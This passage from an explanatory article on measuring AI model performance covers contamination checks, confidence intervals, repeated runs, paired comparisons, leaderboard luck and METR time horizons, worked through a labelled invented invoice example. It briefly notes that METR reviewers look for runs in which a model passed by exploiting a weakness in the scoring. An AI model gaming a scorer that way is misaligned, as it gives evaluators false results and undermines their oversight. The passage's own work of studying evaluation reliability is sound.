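A model may also score lower on the new versions because they are harder, so the tester needs to compare it with a model that can't have memorised the published items. Suppose model X scores 95% on the published items and 80% on the new versions, while model Y, whose training ended before the items were published, scores 85% and 82%. Model Y's fall of 3 points is a rough estimate of the extra difficulty. Model X fell 15 points, and the other 12 are a sign of contamination. If model X also keeps giving the old answers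 to the new versions, contamination is almost certain.

A similar error appears in Humanity's First Exam. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. When it solved the familiar version, though, the model was recalling a famous riddle, which doesn't show that it had seen the benchmark.

Red herrings are less useful for detecting contamination, because a memorised answer is still right when the extra passage is there. Akimitsu says the exam avoids contamination but doesn't test for it. Anything the model had memorised about a problem would help it on both versions, so the comparison between them is still fair.

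Testers can also keep their items private. Akimitsu releases the exam problems only to researchers who agree not to republish them or train models on them. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and withheld the other 432, so they can later check whether models improve faster on the public ones. Private items still carry some risk, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's service sends the items to the developer. Items written after a model's training ended are safer, at least the first time someone uses them.

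A gap between public and private items can have other causes. In March 2026, METR compared models' 50% time horizons with and without its public tasks, which made up about 15% of its 228 tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Removing the public tasks raised or lowered the horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

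At first sight, this looks like memorisation. METR had several reasons to doubt it:

- Anthropic said that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.
- METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised information about the tasks behind the gap.
- Nearly all of the gap came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that ask the model to make something work better. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks of this type.

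All five RE-Bench tasks were public, so removing the public tasks also removed all of RE-Bench. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of having seen a task from the effect of being good at that type of task. New private tasks of the same type could. METR thinks the gap mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result. Its margins of error are often a factor of two in each direction, so the lower figure is within the usual uncertainty. METR's explanation seems more likely than memorisation, though it depends partly on trusting the developer. The evidence of memorisation is much weaker here than in OpenAI's finding about SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 reproduced a programmer's exact correction.

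### Repeats and variants for the invoice test

Contamination is a minor worry for the invented firm, since its invoices have never been public. It is more interested in why the chatbot fails. It takes four invoices of 40 lines, runs each six times with the prompt it has already fixed, and gets these invented results:

| Invoice | Right out of 6 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 100% | 100% |
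| Q | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| R | 5 | 100% | 33% |
| S | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 71% | 75% | 58% |

The errors on invoices R and S need different remedies. On R, the chatbot made a one-off error, and the firm could catch most such errors by running every invoice three times and sending it to an employee if the totals differ. On S, the chatbot gave the same wrong total six times, so the error would have passed that check.

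The firm therefore makes variants of invoice S. With new product names and prices, the chatbot still gets all six totals wrong. When the firm removes a credit note halfway down, the chatbot gets all six right. It had been adding the credit instead of subtracting it. The firm also adds an irrelevant line to invoice P, of a kind that real invoices contain, showing last month's balance as already paid. The chatbot includes the old balance in two of its six totals.

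The firm keeps all these variants out of its main success rate. It wrote them to find faults, so they aren't typical of its invoices, just as the questions in Humanity's First Exam aren't typical of easy questions. The firm also learns much less about its other invoices from near copies of one invoice than from the same number of new ones. If it adds a sentence about credit notes and old balances to the prompt, it again needs new invoices to test the revised prompt.

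## How many questions to ask and how certain the result is

The invented firm now runs its test, giving the chatbot 50 invoices at each of the five levels, one time each. The chatbot gets 184 of the 250 totals right, and its accuracy varies greatly between levels.

| Lines | Right out of 50 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| 10 | 49 | 98% | 90% to 100% |
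| 20 | 44 | 88% | 76% to 94% |
| 40 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 80 | 11 | 22% | 13% to 35% |

Weighting each rate by that level's share of the firm's invoices gives 89.8%, well short of the 98% the firm requires. Another sample of 50 invoices per level would have given somewhat different counts, so the firm also needs to know how far these rates could be from the true ones.

### An interval for each level

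The intervals in the table come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For an observed success rate *p̂* in *n* trials, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

For the 40-line invoices, *p̂* is 0.6 and *n* is 50. The middle of the interval is 59.3% and the margin is 13.1 points each way, so the interval runs from 46% to 72%.

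The usual textbook interval is *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical distance that chance moves a result. The textbook method calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so the margin is zero after a perfect score. For 49 right out of 50, the interval runs from 94% to an impossible 102%. Wilson's method instead calculates a standard error for each possible true rate, and keeps the rate if the observed result is within 1.96 of those standard errors. If the chatbot's true rate on 5-line invoices were 92.9%, the standard error for 50 invoices would be 3.6 points and a perfect score would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate, so 92.9% is the lowest rate the method keeps.

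The weighted average needs an interval too. One way to get it is to draw a random success rate for each level from the Beta distribution used earlier for a single success, calculate the weighted average, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages runs from about 85% to 91%, so the chatbot has clearly failed the firm's test.

### What fifty perfect answers can't show

The firm might still want to use the chatbot for 5-line invoices, where it got all fifty answers right. But the interval for that level goes down to 93%, so the result doesn't establish that the chatbot is right 98% of the time.

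The rule of three gives the number of error-free trials needed to show that a failure rate is below a given level. A chatbot with failure rate *f* gets *n* invoices right in a row with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This probability falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without an error, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

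| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed without an error |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 50 |
| Below 2% | 150 |
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 |

(Wilson's interval allows a failure rate of up to 7% after fifty successes, slightly more than the rule of three, because it leaves out 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end.)

These numbers are minimums because they assume no errors, and even a good chatbot can easily make one. A chatbot that gets 0.5% of invoices wrong is well within a 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of getting 300 in a row right. With one error, the firm would need about 475 trials in total to support the same claim. The firm also thought of limiting the chatbot to short invoices only after seeing the results, so it needs at least 150 fresh invoices to test the claim about short ones.

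### Four runs of fifty invoices

Running the same 50 invoices four times each gives 200 answers but not 200 independent trials, because answers to the same invoice tend to agree. The chatbot got invoice S wrong six times out of six, and the five failures after the first added no information about any other invoice.

The correlation within an invoice, *ρ*, measures how much of the variation in single answers comes from differences between invoices. It is 0 if every invoice has the same success rate, and 1 if the chatbot always gets some invoices right and always gets the others wrong. If the firm runs *N* invoices *K* times each, the answers are worth

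$$\frac{NK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With 50 invoices, four runs and a correlation of 0.6, that is 200/2.8, or about 71.

| Runs of each of 50 invoices | Answers | Worth in independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 63 |
| 4 | 200 | 71 |
| 10 | 500 | 78 |
| No limit | No limit | 83 |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, and perhaps low. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. The correlation between a model's answers to the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Treating a model's 495 answers as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the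 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simple way to avoid the mistake, which is to average the runs for each question and then calculate the standard error from those averages. The firm would have 50 averages, however many times it ran each invoice.

Different questions can also be related. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each word problem, and scored one small model on them. When the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the right score only about half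 the time. The firm avoids this problem by drawing at random from all its invoices. If it took ten invoices from each of five customers, those from the same customer would probably share layouts and discount clauses, so the 50 invoices would provide less information than 50 independent ones.

### When to add invoices and when to add runs

Adding new invoices usually improves precision more than rerunning the same ones. If the correlation between runs on the same invoice is 0.6, unlimited runs narrow the interval by only 23%, while running twice as many invoices once each narrows it by 29%. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' test, unlimited runs would have narrowed it by 14%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about MMLU, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the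 variance in scores. Its method used a fixed budget for more questions first, and for different prompt wordings only when the available questions had run out.

Running each question several times helps more when many questions are moderately difficult. In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and unlimited runs would remove two thirds of the variance, narrowing the interval by 42%. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and answers would probably vary more between runs at higher temperatures.

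New questions can also be expensive, since someone has to write them and check the answers. If an item costs *c*<sub>item</sub> to prepare and each run costs *c*<sub>run</sub>, the best number of runs per item is

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

Suppose checking an invoice's total costs the firm 1 euro and each run of the model costs 5 cents. If the correlation between runs on the same invoice is 0.6, the best number of runs per invoice is 3.7. For 100 euros, the firm could run about 95 invoices once each, or 83 invoices four times each, which would give an estimate as precise as one from 119 independent trials.

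The firm also needs some repeats to estimate the correlation, and Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough. It needs more runs if it wants to know pass^k, or if it totals the same 50 invoices every month and only cares about those.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to avoid repeated runs. If every question in the example with evenly spread success rates were true or false, a model at temperature zero would always be right on questions where its success rate had been above 50%, and always wrong on the rest. A single run would be no more precise than before, and further runs would no longer help. Users might also never choose to run the model at that setting.

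### Comparing two models on the same invoices

The firm then tries a second model (model B) on the same 250 invoices it gave the original chatbot (model A). The results are again invented.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 164 | 20 |
| **A wrong** | 8 | 58 |

Model A got 73.6% right and model B 68.8%, a gap of 4.8 points. If the firm had only these two percentages, it would have to combine the models' separate standard errors, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the gap. The 95% interval would run from −3.1 to 12.7 points, so either model could be better.

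With the results for each invoice, the firm can do much better. Both models failed 58 invoices, mostly very long ones, and both succeeded on 164. Those 222 invoices don't favour either model, and only the other 28 separate them. If *b* and *c* are the numbers that only A and only B got right, the paired standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{250}\sqrt{28-\frac{12^2}{250}}=2.1\text{ points}$$

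The interval now runs from 0.7 to 8.9 points, which suggests that model A is better on this mix of invoices. The firm would have needed about 930 invoices for each model to get the same precision from separate samples.

A rougher check doesn't require a standard error. If the models were equally good, each of the 28 invoices would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split of 20 to 8 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen 3.6% of the time.

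Pairing works because models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller calls it a "free" gain in precision and recommends it whenever two models have answered the same questions. Miller also gives a formula for planning such a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where *v* is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on a question. In the firm's results *v* is 0.11, so detecting a gap of 3 points would take about 960 invoices. With 250, the firm could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more. It was somewhat lucky to detect one of 4.8, and when a test is this small, the gaps that pass it tend to be overestimates.

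### Three views on the right formula

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger population and recommends ordinary standard errors, which assume that averages follow a normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on standard errors contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals based on a uniform prior came much closer to 95%.

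Bowyer and colleagues answer the objection that the normal approximation is usually good enough by noting that nobody knows in advance how many questions it requires. The better methods are about as easy to use and no worse in large tests. This argument is convincing for a single success rate. The choice of method hardly matters for the firm's 250 invoices taken together, where the textbook interval is 68.1% to 79.1% and Wilson's is 67.8% to 78.7%, but it matters a great deal for the 50 short invoices.

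Uncertainty is harder to estimate when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. Miller adjusts the standard error for the correlation within groups, and on one reading benchmark the adjustment tripled the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that this adjustment fails in small tests. They recommend a statistical model of the groups instead, which requires an assumption about how success rates vary between groups. Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results and widens the interval accordingly. On the ten-template tests, this raised the share of intervals containing the right score to 93%.

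NIST puts more emphasis on deciding what the score should describe. Its 2026 report uses the results of 22 models on three benchmarks to compare methods. Miller's basic standard error is valid for generalized accuracy (success on similar questions in general), but too large for benchmark accuracy (success on the test's own questions), because the choice of questions then adds no uncertainty.

NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which work much like item response theory and gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods did. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which the method offers some ways to check. The method suits a laboratory with many models and repeated runs. The firm is comparing one chatbot with a rival, so Wilson's formula and a paired comparison are enough.

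### The best of many results

A 95% interval misses the true rate about one time in twenty, so a tester who calculates many intervals should expect some misses. The chance that all five intervals in the firm's table contain the true rates is about 77%. The tester can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of intervals, which here means using 99% intervals. The interval for 40-line invoices then widens from 46–72% to 42–76%.

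Reporting only the best result causes a larger error, because the winner is often lucky as well as good, as the earlier example with ten equally good prompts showed for a single test. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of luck on public leaderboards by repeatedly ranking the models on smaller random sets of a benchmark's tasks and measuring how far the winner's score on each set exceeded its score on all the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 models and 500 tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was luck. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Thirteen models were too close to the top to tell which was best.

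Small gaps are also common further down the leaderboard. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that 391 were too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better. A leaderboard doesn't show how many versions a developer tried in private. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on another public platform before one release and published the best. Versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so 27 of them inflate the best score less than 27 unrelated models would. In Yang and Chen's examples, the effect was equivalent to 5 to 19 independent tries.

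Tuning prompts has the same effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference figure that gave every shortlisted prompt nearly the same weight, depending on the subject and the search method. Part of that gap was real, because some prompts were better than others. A fairer comparison is to choose the prompt on one half of the questions and score it on the other half, many times over. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the best prompt's score on all the questions. The invented firm avoided this error by choosing its prompt on separate invoices.

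### Difficulty estimates from a few models

A tester may also want to know which questions are hard. Adding questions makes the estimate of a model's ability more precise, but estimating a question's difficulty more precisely requires more models, and repeated runs of the same model don't count as more models. In the simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the error in the difficulty estimates fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models.

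With only a few models, luck can easily look like difficulty. Suppose the firm tries three models on 250 invoices, and every model has a 70% chance of success on every invoice. All three models will fail on about seven invoices (250 × 0.3³), even though those invoices are no harder than the rest. If the firm reran the models on only those seven, each would get about 70% right and seem to have improved. An unchanged GPT-3 would have seemed to improve in the same way in Alexander's rerun of its old failures.

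## Reading success rates from easy tasks to hard ones

The invented firm's five success rates, plotted against invoice length, form a success curve, which shows how often a model succeeds at each level of difficulty. The chatbot's curve falls from 100% at 5 lines to 22% at 80. The colleague's first invoice had five lines, which put it at the easy end of the curve. A chatbot that starts to fail at 20 lines and one that can handle 500 would both have totalled it correctly, so the colleague could not tell from that success where the curve would start to fall.

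### Finding the 80% and 50% points

The firm wants to know the lengths at which the success rate passes 80% and 50%, but both fall between lengths it tested. It could estimate them by joining the percentages with straight lines, but success rates flatten out near 0 and 100%, so statisticians usually work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate.

| Lines | Success rate | Log-odds |
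|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 3.89 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.99 |
| 40 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 80 | 22% | −1.27 |

(The 5-line level has no log-odds, because the chatbot made no errors there and nothing can be divided by zero.)

A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which is 38% of the way down from 1.99 at 20 lines to 0.41 at 40 lines. Because the levels double at each step, the firm calculates the length as 20 × 2<sup>0.38</sup>, or about 26 lines. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, which is 24% of the way from the log-odds at 40 lines to the log-odds at 80 lines, so the length is 40 × 2<sup>0.24</sup>, or about 47 lines.

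Fifty invoices per level give only rough estimates of these points. The 95% interval runs from about 20 to 33 lines for the 80% point and from about 39 to 57 for the 50% point. The choice of scale matters less here, since counting in plain lines instead of doublings would move the points to 28 and 50.

The firm most needs to know the number of lines at which the chatbot's success rate falls below the required 98%, and this is the hardest point to estimate. The observed rate at 10 lines was 98%, but the interval for that level went down to 90%. Near the top of the curve, one more or one fewer failure moves the estimate a long way.

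### Human time as the scale

If difficulty is measured by human working time instead of lines, the 50% point on a success curve is METR's 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores had risen quickly without making clear what the models could do in practice.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added to the test tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

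METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, from 170 tasks to 228, because the old tasks had become too easy. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The data on these 228 tasks are still the best material for seeing how a time horizon works and where it can go wrong, because they are public and other researchers have reanalysed them. Many of the figures below are for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026 that Anthropic has since replaced.

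The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can from the same instructions the models get. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

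These times are rough. METR compared different people's times on the same tasks and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging four attempts would reduce that factor to about 1.6. But 29% of the tasks have no valid timings, usually because too few people succeeded, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those. 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

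The errors also push the times in both directions. METR thinks its times are too long for someone who already knows the project, because the people it hires start without that knowledge, much like a new employee. The longest recorded times are probably also overestimates, because many of them will be long partly by chance. On the other hand, counting only successful attempts makes the times too short, because it leaves out everyone who worked for hours and gave up. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that taking the failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Nobody has worked out how far these errors cancel.

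### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR usually runs a model six to eight times on each task and marks every run as a pass or a fail. (Reviewers also look for runs in which the model got its pass by exploiting a weakness in the scoring.) It then fits this curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. This is the formula from item response theory with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty, so the difficulty comes from human completion times instead of from models' answers. The fit finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight.

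When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For any other success rate *p*, solving the formula for *t* gives

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The invented firm can fit the same curve to its invoices, using lines instead of hours. The fit gives *h* = 47 lines and *β* = 2.45. The 80% point is then 47 × 0.57, or 27 lines, one more than interpolation gave.

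Opus 4.6 had a much flatter curve. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only a little over one hour, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. Halving the length of a task at the 50% horizon would raise Opus 4.6's success rate to about 60%, compared with 85% for the chatbot and its invoices. Reporting a single number for each system would hide this difference. Someone who needs reliable work should look at the 80% horizon first.

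METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but the invented firm, with its 98% requirement, can't use it to work out how long a task it can safely hand over.

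The intervals are wide. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve each time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure of 12 hours literally. Few tasks were long enough to show where the model started to fail, and the human times for those tasks were the most likely to be guesses.

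### What a 50% horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The test tasks come from a few technical fields, so the horizon doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours. METR expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude.

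A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of about that length, but it is easy to misread as the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on each of these tasks, six runs would all have given the same result on only about 3% of them.

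So a user can't tell from the horizon whether GPT-5 can do one particular two-hour task. A few trial runs would often show whether the task belongs to the third that GPT-5 could do or the third it couldn't.

GPT-5 was typical in this respect. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at every set of repeated runs in METR's data, covering 26 models. They found that 83% of the sets were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and METR's kind of curve gave the right chance of success for every task. The time a task takes humans explains part of what makes it hard for a model, and the unanimous failures on short tasks and unanimous passes on long ones reflect other factors.

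The length of a task also depends on what counts as one task. METR's tasks have to be coherent pieces of work that can't be divided among several people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, most of the firm's 80-line invoices are not long tasks, since eight clerks could each total ten lines. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes the next problem.

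### Does success fall smoothly?

METR's formula assumes that success falls steadily as the logarithm of human time rises, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting a curve to the data that could bend instead of a straight line. They still required that longer tasks be no easier on average.

The line relating task length to difficulty for models was nearly straight, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A half-hour task in METR's set was hardly more difficult for models than a two-minute one. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 300 took a much larger one. Both jumps have the same height on METR's chart.

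Nguyen and Fithian also fitted each version of the curve to some task families and scored its predictions on the others. Their bent versions beat the straight line on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 period. The curves were nearly the same for the strongest models, so the flat stretch changes the earlier part of the trend more than the recent part.

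A flat stretch might mean that nothing predicts difficulty well in that range, or that some measure other than human time would. On METR's software tasks, the time people need is strongly connected overall to whether models succeed, but human time can fail as a scale elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where human time had little to do with model success, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak connection across a broad range of office work.

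The other departure from a smooth curve is at the easy end. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting the curve heavily penalizes a failure where the predicted success rate is 99.9%, so even one such failure makes the whole curve shallower.

METR showed how much this matters in March 2026, when it took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

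The same thing can happen with the invented invoices. Suppose the firm had tested nothing longer than 40 lines. Its curve would put the 50% point at about 46 lines, just past the longest invoices tested. If the chatbot had also got three of the fifty 5-line invoices wrong, the curve would be shallower and cross 50% at about 57 lines, so the extra mistakes would make the chatbot look better at long invoices. With the 80-line results included, the same three mistakes hardly move the 50% point, because there are then results on both sides of it to constrain the curve. The 80% point still drops from 27 lines to 23.

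METR tried a range of other curves, including one that caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%. Among the reasonable curves, estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. A version that gives all models the same steepness made the best predictions on held-out tasks. Earlier that month, METR had also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. None of these changes moves the estimate for Opus 4.6 outside its very wide interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

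Most readers of a success curve would benefit from looking at the observed rates as well as the fitted line, because a line fitted through five points can hide a drop in success on easy tasks that is obvious in the table.

### Judgement and ordinary research work

Every task in the older METR set has a clear goal that a program can check. Work of this kind is also the easiest to train models on, because an automatic check can reward each success. The November 2026 update therefore included tasks without automatic checks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

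Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true only if a design can pass the bar without being one that METR would use. The ratings are more informative about the trend, though a change from one verbal grade to the next is much less precise than a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

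Figures from OpenAI show what happens when the tasks come from people's actual work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two lengths of task:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
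|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months but is still far below what METR's figures would suggest. If we plot the two October rates at the middle of their bands, a curve through them crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 15 minutes. These estimates are weak because they rest on only two points, and the 80% figure is especially weak because it lies well outside both bands.

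Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, focuses his criticism on the gap. He estimates that the best models in September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. He concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

Part of the gap is surely real. METR itself has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The factor of 133 is less convincing. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from an index that combines many other benchmarks, not from a METR measurement. The people at OpenAI who estimated task lengths also did so without timing anyone, and METR's analysis suggests that noisy lengths lower an 80% horizon.

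An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could finish alone. Suppose 15% of the tasks people hand to an agent need a password or a decision from somebody else. To reach 80% overall, the agent would have to complete 94% of the remaining tasks. If the share were above 20%, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was. A manager who wants to know how much work the agent will finish should count these failures, but someone studying the agent's ability should separate them.

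Even within one company, success depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for users. A curve that averages over both would understate the agents' success at monitoring and overstate their success at writing that code.

### Hard tasks done, easy tasks failed

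Two studies from 2024 showed that, for the models of that time, success on a hard task did not reliably mean success on easier ones. By contrast, a person who can do a task that takes a professional all day can usually do a five-minute one.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested successive GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks including sums, anagrams and questions about geography and science. They graded each by how hard people would find it. Success fell as difficulty rose, but the larger and more heavily trained models still made mistakes on easy questions, so users couldn't stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. These models were also less likely than older ones to avoid a question they couldn't answer, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

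Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption more directly in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* They wrote pairs of questions, one strictly harder than the other, and calculated how often a model that solved the hard one also solved the easy one. GPT-4 had the best result, at 92.2%. This figure is difficult to interpret without knowing how much higher it is than GPT-4's success rate on all the easy questions. If that rate was also 92.2%, GPT-4 was no more likely to solve an easy question when it had solved the harder one.

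Models have improved greatly since then and fail easy tasks less often, but they still fail some. Opus 4.6 completed tasks that take people a full working day, but it also failed some that take less than 15 minutes, and METR's recalculation was only possible because of those failures. On Humanity's First Exam, which collects easy questions that earlier models got wrong, the strongest model still failed about 2% of single attempts. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but occasionally misread detailed instructions.

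Some of these failures are random slips, which a second attempt will usually correct. Others happen when a task is easy on one scale and hard on another. The invented chatbot added credit notes instead of subtracting them, so it could total an ordinary 80-line invoice correctly but would always fail a 5-line one with a credit note. The shorter invoice was easy by line count, but that was the wrong scale because the difficulty came from the credit note.

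To find out which kind of failure it has, the firm can make its own pairs by taking long invoices that the chatbot totalled correctly and cutting each down to its first five lines. It then runs each short version several times. If the chatbot fails one version consistently, the firm should look for something unusual in those five lines, but scattered failures are slips.

Easy tasks deserve this attention because they are common. Invoices of about five lines make up 45% of the firm's work. Even if the model succeeds on 80-line invoices, a 2% failure rate on the five-line ones would add 0.9 percentage points to the overall error rate, nearly half of the 2% that the firm allows.

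### Beyond the hardest level

The invented firm tested no lists longer than 80 lines. Extending the fitted curve to 160 lines gives a success rate of about 5%, which is a fair first guess if the chatbot keeps working in the same way. The actual rate would be far lower if the reply ran out of space, and far higher if the chatbot were allowed to write a small program for long lists. The results up to 80 lines can't rule out either change.

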